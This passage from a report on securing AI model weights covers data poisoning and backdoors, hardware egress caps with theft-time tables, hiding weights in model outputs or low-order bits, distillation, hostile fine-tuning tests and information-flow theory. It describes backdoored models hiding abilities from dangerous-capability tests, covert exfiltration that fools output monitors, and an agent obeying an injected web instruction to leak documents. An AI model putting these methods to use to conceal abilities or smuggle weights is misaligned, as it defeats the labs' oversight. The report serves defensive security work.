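The decision should also be easy to revisit. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to record which version of a detector screened which data, so that they can screen it again when detection improves significantly. If a better detector finds poison in one source next year, the lab can use its provenance records to find what else came from that source and which models were trained on its data. Guo and Tomlinson go further and call for custody records that run from a document's arrival to its influence on the weights. Recording the arrival is bookkeeping, but tracing the influence is much harder, because every training step adjusts the weights using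 many documents together.

### Testing the trained model

A lab can also look for the effects of poison in the finished model, but ordinary tests of ability don't help. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%. On prompts without the trigger, the finished agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would need luck to find it, so a clean result shows only that the model behaved well on the inputs the tester tried.

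Training a small trial model on the same data first would be cheaper than finding a backdoor in the full-size one. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a small model would pick up the same backdoor from the same number of documents. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model showed the behaviour far less often than the largest, so a trial could miss a backdoor that works at full size.

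Draganov and colleagues recommend adding audits of the trained model and "white-box" methods, which examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. White-box methods require access to the weights, so a lab that wants outsiders to check its models for poison has to let them work inside the protected network or send the weights out.

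## Limiting how much data can leave

Even a lab that never releases its weights has to let the model's answers, code and test results out of the network that holds them, because people and programs elsewhere need these outputs. No lab has enough reviewers to check each output, as a classified network would. Review would also be a weak defence, because a thief can hide pieces of the weights in harmless-looking text. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, and it works without anyone reading the data. It relies on the weights being so large that getting them out under the cap would take months or years.

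### Weight Enclaves

The *SL5 Standard*, by Thiergart and colleagues, puts such a cap on the data leaving each Weight Enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights. Training, fine-tuning, answering prompts and research on the model's internal workings take place inside an enclave. Staff and AI agents send requests to the enclave and receive answers from within the wider SL5 network, which has no connection to any outside network. A thief would have to move the weights across the enclave's boundary and then out of the wider network, perhaps by carrying them out of the building.

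Processors in an enclave run only code that the lab has tested and signed. An attacker who controls the computer around a processor might still combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. Thiergart and colleagues write that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration" (exfiltration means smuggling data out), limits the damage by requiring hardware that caps the rate of outgoing data. A transmitter with a fixed clock speed can't send any faster even if an attacker controls the computers behind it, whereas a software limit would fail once the attacker controlled the machine running it.

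A low cap hampers legitimate work, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less. The lab can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. It can remove a model's written reasoning and send only the answer, or combine many test results into a summary. The strongest model can also write a short plan for an experiment and leave weaker models outside the enclave to write the code.

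The cap on outbound data in SC-7(10) relies on the weights being substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say a lab needs other controls when they aren't. They leave open how large the cap should be, saying it depends on the size of the model and the attackers the lab expects.

### How long a theft would take

The time T that a thief needs is

T = S / (k × f × B)

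S is the size of the weights and B is the cap. The compression factor k is how many times smaller the thief can make the weights before sending them, and f is the share of the cap that the thief can use.

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and k and f are both 1. At 1 MB/s, the theft takes 11.6 days. At 10 kB/s, it takes 3.2 years, and by then the lab would probably have replaced the model with a better one. The result depends heavily on k and f.

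| Compression factor k | 1 MB/s, f = 1 | 1 MB/s, f = 0.1 | 10 kB/s, f = 1 | 10 kB/s, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 days | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1.3 | 9 days | 90 days | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 16 | 17 hours | 7 days | 72 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 11.6 days | 116 days |

A company that wants to keep the model's full quality can achieve a k of about 1.3. Cloudflare's *Unweight* describes a method that made a language model 22% smaller without losing quality. A thief can accept more damage and retrain the model afterwards to repair it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that a thief could probably compress the weights this way to about one bit per parameter, and perhaps further. If the lab stores each parameter in 16 bits, that makes k 16. A cautious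 lab might plan for 100, since compression methods improve. However, the thief has to compress the weights inside the enclave, which takes computing time and probably code that the lab never signed.

The share f depends on how much the thief is willing to risk sending. At f = 1, the thief uses the whole link and blocks every legitimate answer, which staff would notice within minutes. But a lab has to set the cap above its average traffic to leave room for peaks. If the average is 60% of the cap, a thief could fill the idle 40% without delaying legitimate traffic, although a record of the traffic would show that the link was always full.

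A thief can also hide the weights in real answers. Suppose the model has four equally good words to choose from once in every ten tokens. Malware that controls this choice can encode two bits of the weights in it. If each token takes up 16 bits on the link, two of every 160 bits carry stolen data, so f is 1/80. Stealing 1 TB through a 1 MB/s link would then take two and a half years without compression, or 58 days with k = 16.

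*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how to catch this kind of theft by checking that outgoing messages are what the model would have produced. For example, if the lab fixes the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words, a trusted computer can rerun some of the requests and compare the answers. The paper also recommends an egress limit and a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. Malware inside the network would then need an outside accomplice to send requests, and the lab could try to catch the accomplice by verifying its users' identities.

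Quick detection makes even a fairly short T useful. At 10 kB/s with k = 16, a theft at full speed takes 72 days. If the lab notices after one day and cuts the link, the thief has 1.4% of the compressed weights, which is probably worthless.

The formula also assumes one copy of the weights behind one capped boundary. If a lab keeps identical copies in ten enclaves, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different tenth from each and finish in a tenth of the time.

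### Secrets too small for a cap

A 256-bit encryption key would cross a 10 kB/s link in about 3 milliseconds. To make stealing the key take 3.2 years, the lab would have to slow the link to one bit every four and a half days, which is too slow for any useful work and far below even the Orange Book's threshold for auditing covert channels.

Labs encrypt weights when they store or move them. A thief who already has an encrypted copy, perhaps from a stolen backup disc, needs only the 32-byte key, so S in the formula falls from 1 TB to 32 bytes. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want each AI chip in an enclave to keep its keys in a separate secure component that the surrounding computer can't read.

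A private add-on to a public model is another small secret. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post, considers an organisation whose only secret is a 100 MB adapter, trained to specialise a model that anyone can download. If the organisation normally sends out 1 GB a day and caps outgoing data at that level, a thief could take the adapter in 2.4 hours.

Caps are equally weak against poisoned data coming in. At two bytes per token, the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would cross a 10 kB/s link in less than 90 seconds.

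### Caps in practice

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed protecting AI models this way. He estimated about a 60% chance that restricting uploads and making a serious effort to compress the model's outputs would be a useful defence, even without strong guarantees.

Anthropic has since put a version of this cap into use. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" egress controls around the systems that hold Anthropic's weights, and calls them more experimental than the company's other new measures. It gives no figure for the cap. An early benefit was that Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect intruders. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult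 to get the weights out before being noticed. Thiergart and colleagues go further and want a cap that prevents theft even if nobody notices. Anthropic's protections also do not cover state attackers who target the company specifically, or insiders with access to the weights.

In *So you think you can airgap?*, a talk at the BSidesSF security conference, Edher (2026) explained why Anthropic, where Edher works, hasn't disconnected its training clusters. According to the conference summary, a true air gap is impractical when researchers work remotely. Anthropic instead relies on the weights being several terabytes while legitimate traffic is only megabytes per second. By the formula, 3 TB of weights would take 11.6 days to leave under a 3 MB/s cap, or 17 hours for a thief with k = 16. A cap at that level is useful mainly because it gives the company time to detect and stop a theft. Anthropic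 wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks, and that the egress controls were a step in that direction.

Official guidance has only begun to mention the idea. Guo and Tomlinson write in their July 2026 draft for NIST that some high-security AI data centres can limit how fast data passes through their gateways in both directions, but they don't require this or suggest a rate.

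### Whether the outputs are small enough

For a model that serves the public, the assumption behind SC-7(10) is probably false. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI's models write about 1 TB of text a day, and that a frontier model's weights also take up about 1 TB. OpenAI could not cap output below 1 TB a day without cutting off customers, so a thief who took over the whole link could send out the weights in one day. The estimate is rough, since it multiplies the traffic of a smaller service, OpenRouter, by a guess. A reader of the post used other companies' figures to estimate 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB of weights, which also makes a day's output about as large as the model.

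The SL5 design has an easier task, because its enclaves serve only the lab's own staff and AI agents. To see how much they could send, turn the formula round to find the cap:

B = S / (k × f × T)

If stealing 1 TB of weights must take a thief with k = 16 and f = 1 at least two years, the cap is about 1 kB/s. At two bytes per token, that is 500 tokens a second. If an AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, the link can serve ten agents, far too few for a lab that is automating its research. But much of what an agent writes is reasoning that can stay in the enclave. If only a tenth has to leave, the link can serve 100 agents, and compressing the text tenfold raises that to 1,000. A lab might manage with 1,000 agents if its strongest model mostly wrote plans for weaker ones, but probably not if every programmer and program used it all day.

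### Compressing the outputs

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a lab could shrink a model's text before sending it. Smaller outputs would let the lab lower its cap on outgoing data, which would slow down anyone stealing model weights.

Their first method keeps every word. The computers on each side of the boundary run the same small language model, which predicts the next token. A token to which the model gives probability p costs about

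−log₂ p bits

so a word that the model considers as likely as not costs one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand word costs ten. The receiver makes the same predictions and can reconstruct the text exactly. A common compression program, gzip, reduces most text to about a third of its size. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests, an ordinary small model reduced real chatbot conversations to 18%. Adding adapters trained on particular topics brought this down to 9%, or 10% if the system had to choose the adapter from the user's prompt alone.

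In the second method, the large model restates its answer as briefly as it can while keeping what the user needs, and the system then compresses the result. On mathematics and coding problems, this reduced answers to about 3% of their original size. Generating ten answers and sending the most compressible one reduced them only to 6.3%.

In the third method, a weak model outside the enclave tries to solve a problem, then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its solution for a strong model inside to answer. Each reply takes one bit. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the strong model's computer can run an identical copy of the weak model to generate the same questions. In the main test, the weak model was Anthropic's Haiku and the strong one was Opus. A normal Opus answer to a problem from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, takes about 18,000 bits, so ten bits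 is about 0.06% of that. On other tests the figure was as high as 0.4%.

Haiku was tested on problems that it had got wrong and a stronger model could solve. With ten replies from Opus, it corrected 23% to 72% of its answers on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. These figures overstate the benefit of the replies, because Haiku did nearly as well when Rinberg and colleagues had it answer its own questions. Opus's replies helped most on geometry, where Haiku corrected 37% of its answers with them and 28% without. On the AIME problems, Haiku did better alone, correcting 11% compared with 7%. Much of the improvement therefore came from making Haiku check its work, which requires no data from the enclave.

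In the blog post's example, stealing a 1 TB model takes one day if 1 TB of text leaves each day. Exact compression extends this to about 10 days, and rewriting to about 20. The question method would extend it to 250 days if it always worked, but according to the post, it isn't ready for production.

All these times assume that the thief doesn't compress the weights. If the lab compresses its text tenfold and the thief compresses the weights sixteenfold, the theft takes 15 hours, compared with a day if neither compresses anything. The lab's compression still helps, since this thief would otherwise need only an hour and a half. But compression alone doesn't make a cap strong enough for a model with millions of users.

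Good compression can also make smuggled data harder to recognise. With the exact method, almost any string of random bits decodes into fluent text, because the shared model turns the bits into likely words. Compressed weights look much like random bits, so a piece of the model sent by a thief might look like an ordinary answer to a reviewer on the receiving side. The lab would have to check whether its own model would have given that answer, as *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes.

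### A data centre built with diodes

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for trained models, using security level 5 data centers designed only to run them. Engineers would divide the computers into separate parts, connect the parts with data diodes, and use formal methods (mathematical proof) to check the protocols that carry data between them.

Answers have to come out, so diodes can't close the outward path, and it needs its own guard, as it does on a classified network. A proof can show that the guard passes only messages in the permitted format, but not that those messages contain no hidden bits, so a cap on how much data can leave would still be useful.

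RAND says an organisation could build such a centre today with proven technology. The centre would have limited connections, fixed software and little physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. A company that updates its models every few weeks would find fixed software especially hard to accept. Training models in such a centre would be harder still, because engineers constantly change the code.

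### What the cap guarantees

A hardware cap guarantees that no more than a set number of bytes can cross a boundary in a given time, even if an attacker controls every computer inside. Nobody has to judge what the bytes mean, whereas Bell-LaPadula would require a trusted subject to approve each of these high-to-low transfers. A lab with a cap accepts that some secret data may leak but keeps the leak too small to contain the weights.

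The guarantee doesn't cover other ways out, such as a disc carried through the door or a radio transmitter hidden in a rack. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ban wireless devices from the secure rooms, put the racks that process the weights in shielded enclosures, and require two people to be present for sensitive work. Transfers too large for the cap, including any between sites, have to travel on encrypted discs, which also need guards.

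### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs also use distillation legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

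If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, the whole collection came to about 32 GB, or 3% of a 1 TB model. It would pass through a 1 MB/s cap in nine hours and a 10 kB/s cap in 37 days. Compressing the outputs tenfold and lowering the cap tenfold wouldn't slow the copying, because the same number of answers would still get out. A lower limit for each customer wouldn't help much either, since the fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each.

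Someone who copies a model through distillation, by training a new model on its outputs, gets less than someone who steals the weights, because the new model may be weaker and somebody has to pay to train it. An enclave that serves only the lab's own staff is also much less exposed than a public service, because the copier would first have to get inside the SL5 network. Thiergart and colleagues still list outputs among the assets that a lab must protect, because a rival could use them for distillation.

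For public services, Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording requests and answers and using AI to screen prompts for signs of copying. This may catch careless copiers, but each request can look ordinary on its own. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that existing defences are likely ineffective.

### Algorithmic insights

The methods that make a model better or cheaper to train take up even less data. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some of these insights fit in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Twenty lines of code contain about 1,000 characters and would cross a 10 kB/s link in a tenth of a second, and an employee could also remember them.

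Such insights can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of insights could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. A state that already has large data centres may gain more from those insights than from one set of weights, which newer models will soon overtake.

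Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal an insight, many of which don't involve computers. The experts they consulted considered human spying highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. They also saw major risks in employees revealing too much at conferences or in casual conversation. An enclave does little to prevent either, because the researchers who know the methods work outside it.

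The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or computers have all of it. The categories in a Bell-LaPadula label work this way. At modest levels, compartmentalisation needs little more than good office practice. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on travel and on whom researchers may talk to. Those restrictions would slow research more than a cap on an enclave does, because researchers make progress partly by sharing ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable for a lab to protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

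## Releasing or delivering model weights

An egress limit protects weights that should stay where they are, but labs also send weights out deliberately. These transfers far exceed the limit, so somebody has to approve each one. On a classified network, a reviewer would read the file before the release authority signed it, but nobody can read weights.

### Publishing, copying and delivering

When a lab publishes weights, it lowers their confidentiality label to Public. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone could download.

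Bell-LaPadula allows a lab to copy weights to a cloud company or a customer if the recipient's data centre warrants the same label as the lab's own enclave. If the recipient's security is worse, the copy is a high-to-low transfer, however strict the contract. The contract may require the recipient to delete the files later, but the lab has no sure way to check that this happened.

When a lab delivers model weights to a classified network, it releases its most protected file. For the receiver, this is a low-to-high transfer, because the file comes from a less protected commercial network. Secrecy is rarely an obstacle, since the classified network is probably better protected than the lab, but integrity is harder to satisfy. Under the meet rule, a model trained on open web pages has integrity level 1, so Biba's strict policy would keep it off a more trusted network until someone endorsed it.

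### OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company planned to work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Researchers from three US nuclear weapons laboratories would share it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported on August 28 that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year and was running OpenAI's o3. Its uses would include research on how plutonium ages.

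Neither announcement describes how the weights travelled or what anyone checked when they arrived. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a fuller account from Vox, Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). In Keating's account, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards in May 2025, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases, and Venado moved to the secure network only in August. If so, the weights spent about three months on a less protected machine before moving to the secure network with it. Los Alamos would then have needed to check the weights again or show that nobody had changed them since May.

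The guards protected OpenAI's secret in transit and made the discs harder to swap. The guards couldn't show that the files were sound when they left OpenAI, so the receiver has to check that itself.

Some of the checks are easy. Los Alamos can compare the files' hashes with values that arrive by another route, and make sure that nothing in the files runs when a program opens them. Some common formats for weights can contain executable code, and *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that confirmed 14 malicious files on Hugging Face. Weights are only numbers, so a converter and a small checker can deal with this risk, as with tokenised training text. The software that runs the model can't be simplified this way and needs an ordinary security review.

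A backdoor in the model would pass all of these checks. On a classified network, the model would have some trouble leaking secrets, because its answers can't leave without a review. But it could still give a physicist a wrong answer that looks right. Until there is a good test for backdoors, the receiver should probably keep the model's output at integrity level 1. Scientists could read its suggestions, but nobody would run its code in a weapons simulation until a person had checked it.

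Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argue for running models on isolated networks in places like this. They worry that a cloud provider can see every question, and that hidden biases in a model could influence decisions. Moving the weights onto an isolated network stops the provider from seeing the questions, but any hidden biases come in with the weights.

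The delivery is also hard to reverse. Staff can't simply send back discs they have connected to a classified machine, because under the rules a container takes the label of the system it serves. If Los Alamos ever trained o3 further on secret data, the join rule would give the new weights the label of that data, and most of OpenAI's staff could not see them.

### Why nobody can redact a model

The officer who reviewed the analyst's fault list could read each sentence and black out the one about the northern border. A model like gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, which would take 3,800 years to read at one per second. The reader would learn nothing from them, because each fact depends on many parameters that also contribute to other facts, so no single parameter can be blacked out the way a sentence can.

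A document also stays the same after review, but someone who downloads a model can train it further. The lab therefore has to judge every model that others could make from the one it releases.

Labs therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as memorisation tests. In the basic test, a tester gives the model the beginning of a training document and checks whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. In a more sensitive version, the lab plants a random nine-digit code in the training data and later ranks all billion possible codes by the probability the model assigns them. If the model learned nothing about the planted code, the code has only a one in a million chance of landing in the top thousand, so a high rank shows that the model memorised it.

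A low rank is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model probably doesn't retain similar strings that appeared equally often in its training data. A real secret may appear more often or in several wordings. The test also helps little with a model trained only on public text, since the model's value lies in its capabilities.

### Dangerous-capability tests

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked about misuse of the larger model before releasing gpt-oss. The first was whether someone could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, "High" means giving novices real help in making known biological threats.

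The tests are mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. For one test, biologists with PhDs wrote down laboratory protocols that they had used and that were not online, introduced mistakes, and asked what had gone wrong. OpenAI kept 52 protocols and compared the models with 12 experts.

Testing a model exactly as the public will receive it can be misleading. On a set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, human experts scored about 20%, while gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score doesn't measure how much it knew.

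### Testing after hostile fine-tuning

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked its own model, gpt-oss, to get around this. The company assumed an adversary with good engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

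They first trained gpt-oss with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it expert datasets. They also had o3 insert errors into published protocols for gpt-oss to practise finding. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

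The biology training helped, partly because the model no longer refused. On OpenAI's own tests, the trained model beat o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, when both could browse.

The cybersecurity training barely helped. The model didn't try to search the web in 74% of attempts, and searching turned up something useful in only 4%. By extrapolation, it would have needed 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. In simulated networks, no version of the model broke in without hints. OpenAI reports that its safety advisers concluded the retrained model did not reach High in either field, and the company released the original model.

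This is far better evidence than a refusal rate, but it applies to one kind of attacker in 2025. Wallace and colleagues list ways in which they may have underestimated the model, including small datasets and simple tools. An attacker might also gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers' methods will improve after the test, while the published weights stay available. OpenAI also didn't retrain the other open models in the comparison. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so the error on the second question was on the cautious side.

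### Filtering the training data

A lab can also try to redact the training data before training, while the material is still in documents that can be removed. Wallace and colleagues found little benefit from a mild version of this. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but once gpt-oss was trained not to refuse requests, it did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without the cut.

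In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered much more strictly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of words such as "pathogen". The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small language model rechecked flagged documents during the last phase of training so that the lab could keep harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

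The filtered models did poorly on questions about dual-use biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as long as the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested for comparison. Earlier safeguards, which labs add after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. However, 300 million tokens is only 0.05% of the original training data.

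Filtering satisfies noninterference for the documents it removes, because replacing one discarded document with another doesn't change the weights. But it can't guarantee that the remaining documents don't contain the same facts. Models trained on filtered data could also still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that both supplied such information and fine-tuned the model. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, and probably does little about general skills such as programming, which come from ordinary text.

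### Overwriting the low-order bits

Weights can also conceal data that has nothing to do with the model. A common format stores each weight in 32 bits, of which one gives the sign, eight the rough size and 23 the exact value. Changing the last few bits is like changing the eighth decimal place. An insider could therefore replace them with pieces of another file, and the model would work as before. The space available is

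capacity = number of weights × hidden bits per weight

so an open model with 120 billion parameters and one spare bit in each could hold 15 GB. That would be room for the lab's source code, or for about a quarter of a 1 TB secret model that a thief had compressed sixteenfold. A release that the lab had approved would then carry the stolen data past the egress limit.

GrayShield removes data hidden in model weights by overwriting the low-order bits. Foundjem and colleagues hid two pieces of real malware in four small models, then replaced the last 19 bits of each weight with a pattern. An attacker could recover essentially every hidden bit before the replacement, but afterwards the share of correct bits fell by 49.96 percentage points, to the level of random guessing. The models' accuracy changed by less than 1%, and cleaning a model took 54 milliseconds. Error-correcting codes and repeated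 copies of the malware didn't help the attacker.

The guarantee has a very short proof. If P is the hidden data and the overwriting pattern G doesn't depend on it, then

Pr(G = g | P = p) = Pr(G = g)

for every g and p, so the new bits contain no information about P. Any fixed pattern would do. The Gray code that gives the method its name, in which neighbouring values differ in one bit, mainly disturbs the weights less. Random noise, by contrast, leaves some of the hidden bits intact. It reduced recovery by only 31 points on average.

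The method has not yet been tested on a frontier model, only on models with at most 125 million parameters. Labs also often store weights in 16 bits or fewer, which leaves little to overwrite. Overwriting would not remove data in the higher bits or code elsewhere in the file. It can't remove a backdoor either, because overwriting is designed not to change the model's behaviour. Overwriting also changes the file's hash, so a receiver like Los Alamos should check the developer's signature before cleaning the weights.

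### What, who, where and when

These tests and filters mostly concern the content of a release. In a survey first published in 2005, Sabelfeld and Sands sorted declassification rules by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A bank that prints only the last four digits of a card number limits what it releases, while a rule that only the cardholder can request the number limits who controls the release.

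A lab that publishes a model has to decide whether to release the weights or only access to the model's answers, who may sign off on the release, which machine the file may leave from, and which tests must come first. These decisions are largely independent, so a lab can get three right and the fourth wrong. For example, an engineer might upload the approved weights a week before the tests finish.

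Sabelfeld and Sands also proposed that an authorised release should not hide other leaks. Data encoded in the low-order bits of published weights is one such leak.

### Robust declassification

*Robust declassification* concerns who influences a release. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, explain it this way: if one attack doesn't reveal a secret, no other attack should either. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, compare an attacker who interferes with one who only watches, and require that interfering reveal nothing more. Their example of a violation is one line long:

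p := u × s

Here s is secret, anyone can read p, and the attacker can change u, which starts at zero. Someone who only watches sees p = 0 and learns nothing about s, but an attacker who sets u to 1 sees the secret.

In their notation, ⟦P | A⟧ is everything that happens when program P runs alongside attacker A, including what A learns. The program is robust if

for every attacker A there is a passive attacker A′ such that ⟦P | A⟧ ≈ ⟦P | A′⟧

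If a watcher could have learned as much, the interference gained the attacker nothing.

To satisfy this requirement, a system has to keep untrusted data from influencing its releases or endorse that data first. But endorsement can also be exploited. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can submit the instruction "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer endorses the result as Bob's bid, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. A password checker has the same flaw if malicious code can submit the stored password as the guess.

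Their remedy is *transparent endorsement*, which lets a system endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Bob can't read "Alice's bid plus one", so the auctioneer has to reject it. A system that obeys both conditions has *nonmalleable information flow*. Kanniwadi and Myers define each property by requiring that a particular weaker attacker be able to do as well as the stronger one.

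| Property | Can the weaker attacker change data? | Can it read what the program makes public? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | No | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Only to values it chooses itself | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Only to values it chooses itself | Yes |

### How poisoned data affects a release

Suppose a lab trains a model on open web pages and one restricted record about a virus, then publishes the weights. In the one-line program, the web pages are u, the record is s and the weights are p. Someone who downloads the model and asks about the virus gets nothing from the record. But before training, an attacker could have planted pages that taught the model to complete records in that format word for word. If the published model now prints the record, the release isn't robust, because the attacker learned more by planting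 pages than by only querying the model.

It is unclear whether a few hundred pages could do this to a large model, because the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted produced gibberish or obedience rather than leaks. But the lab can't rule it out by choosing the right people to approve the release, because the attacker would have acted months earlier. Some older definitions don't cover this case. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) notes that its own definition stops untrusted parties from influencing the decision to release a secret, but still allows the release of a secret that they have influenced, so they can affect how much is released.

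The programming language that Cecchetti and colleagues designed closes this gap by requiring data that is both secret and untrusted to remain both. The example weights trained on web pages and the virus research are Restricted and at integrity level 1, so under this rule the lab could neither publish nor endorse them.

A lab therefore has to endorse web data before training on it. Transparent endorsement permits the lab to endorse a web page at intake, because the page's author could read it, but not after training has mixed the page with secrets. A lab that lets in data without good evidence loses the grounds for releasing the weights.

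The same rule catches a less obvious attack. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to copy any internal document into the next report, and one of the lab's AI agents obeys. The page's author never sees the report, just as Bob never sees Alice's bid. If the lab endorses the report as training data for an open model, the document may end up on the internet.

Poisoned training data can also affect the decision to release a model. A backdoored model might score low on every dangerous-capability test and show its full ability only after a trigger. Hostile fine-tuning might expose the hidden ability, but nobody has shown that it reliably would.

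Kanniwadi and Myers prove that for programs that pass their checks, it is enough to consider what an attacker can do at the points where the program endorses or declassifies data. For a lab, this supports putting the most careful reviewers at intake and release. But an attacker can supply any page that the lab will endorse at intake, so the lab still has to decide which pages to endorse. It is simpler to keep secrets out of any model the lab may publish. An attacker then can't use poisoned data to extract secrets from the model, although everyone who downloads it still gets any backdoor the poison created.

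### Whether weights deserve a high label

Many researchers think weights should often be public. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report on the main benefit, which is that researchers around the world can study and repair models they could never afford to build. They add that open models spread power more widely. Safety research also depends on open models. Nief and colleagues could test subliminal learning properly only on open models, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study the effects of filtering. Open weights also let a hospital or a defence laboratory run a model without showing its questions to a cloud provider.

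Supporters can also argue that a single release often changes little. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

The argument for a high label starts from the fact that a release cannot be undone. The International AI Safety Report notes that nobody can roll back every copy of the weights once people have downloaded them. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can block requests or withdraw the model, whereas users of an open model can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. Small increases between releases also add up. If ten releases each score 4 points above the last, no single one changes much, but the frontier moves by 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend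 judging a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds.

The fact that a release can't be undone seems to be the stronger consideration for the most capable models, because a lab that waits can still publish next year. It matters much less for a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. A lab should also separate its two reasons for keeping weights secret. One is their commercial value, which the lab is free to give up and which falls as better models appear. The other is the danger to other people, which the lab has no right to accept on their behalf. That danger doesn't shrink as the model ages, though keeping the model secret achieves less once equally dangerous ones are public.

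Requiring licences to publish weights might also face constitutional objections in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should still include First Amendment protections.

### US export rules

The United States briefly had an export rule for weights but never enforced it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted advanced chips but also created a new category for weights, 4E091. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), this category covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule would have barred companies from exporting these weights to countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only firms headquartered in close US allies could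 have stored them, in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. This was close to a labelling rule because it allowed copies only where they would be protected well enough.

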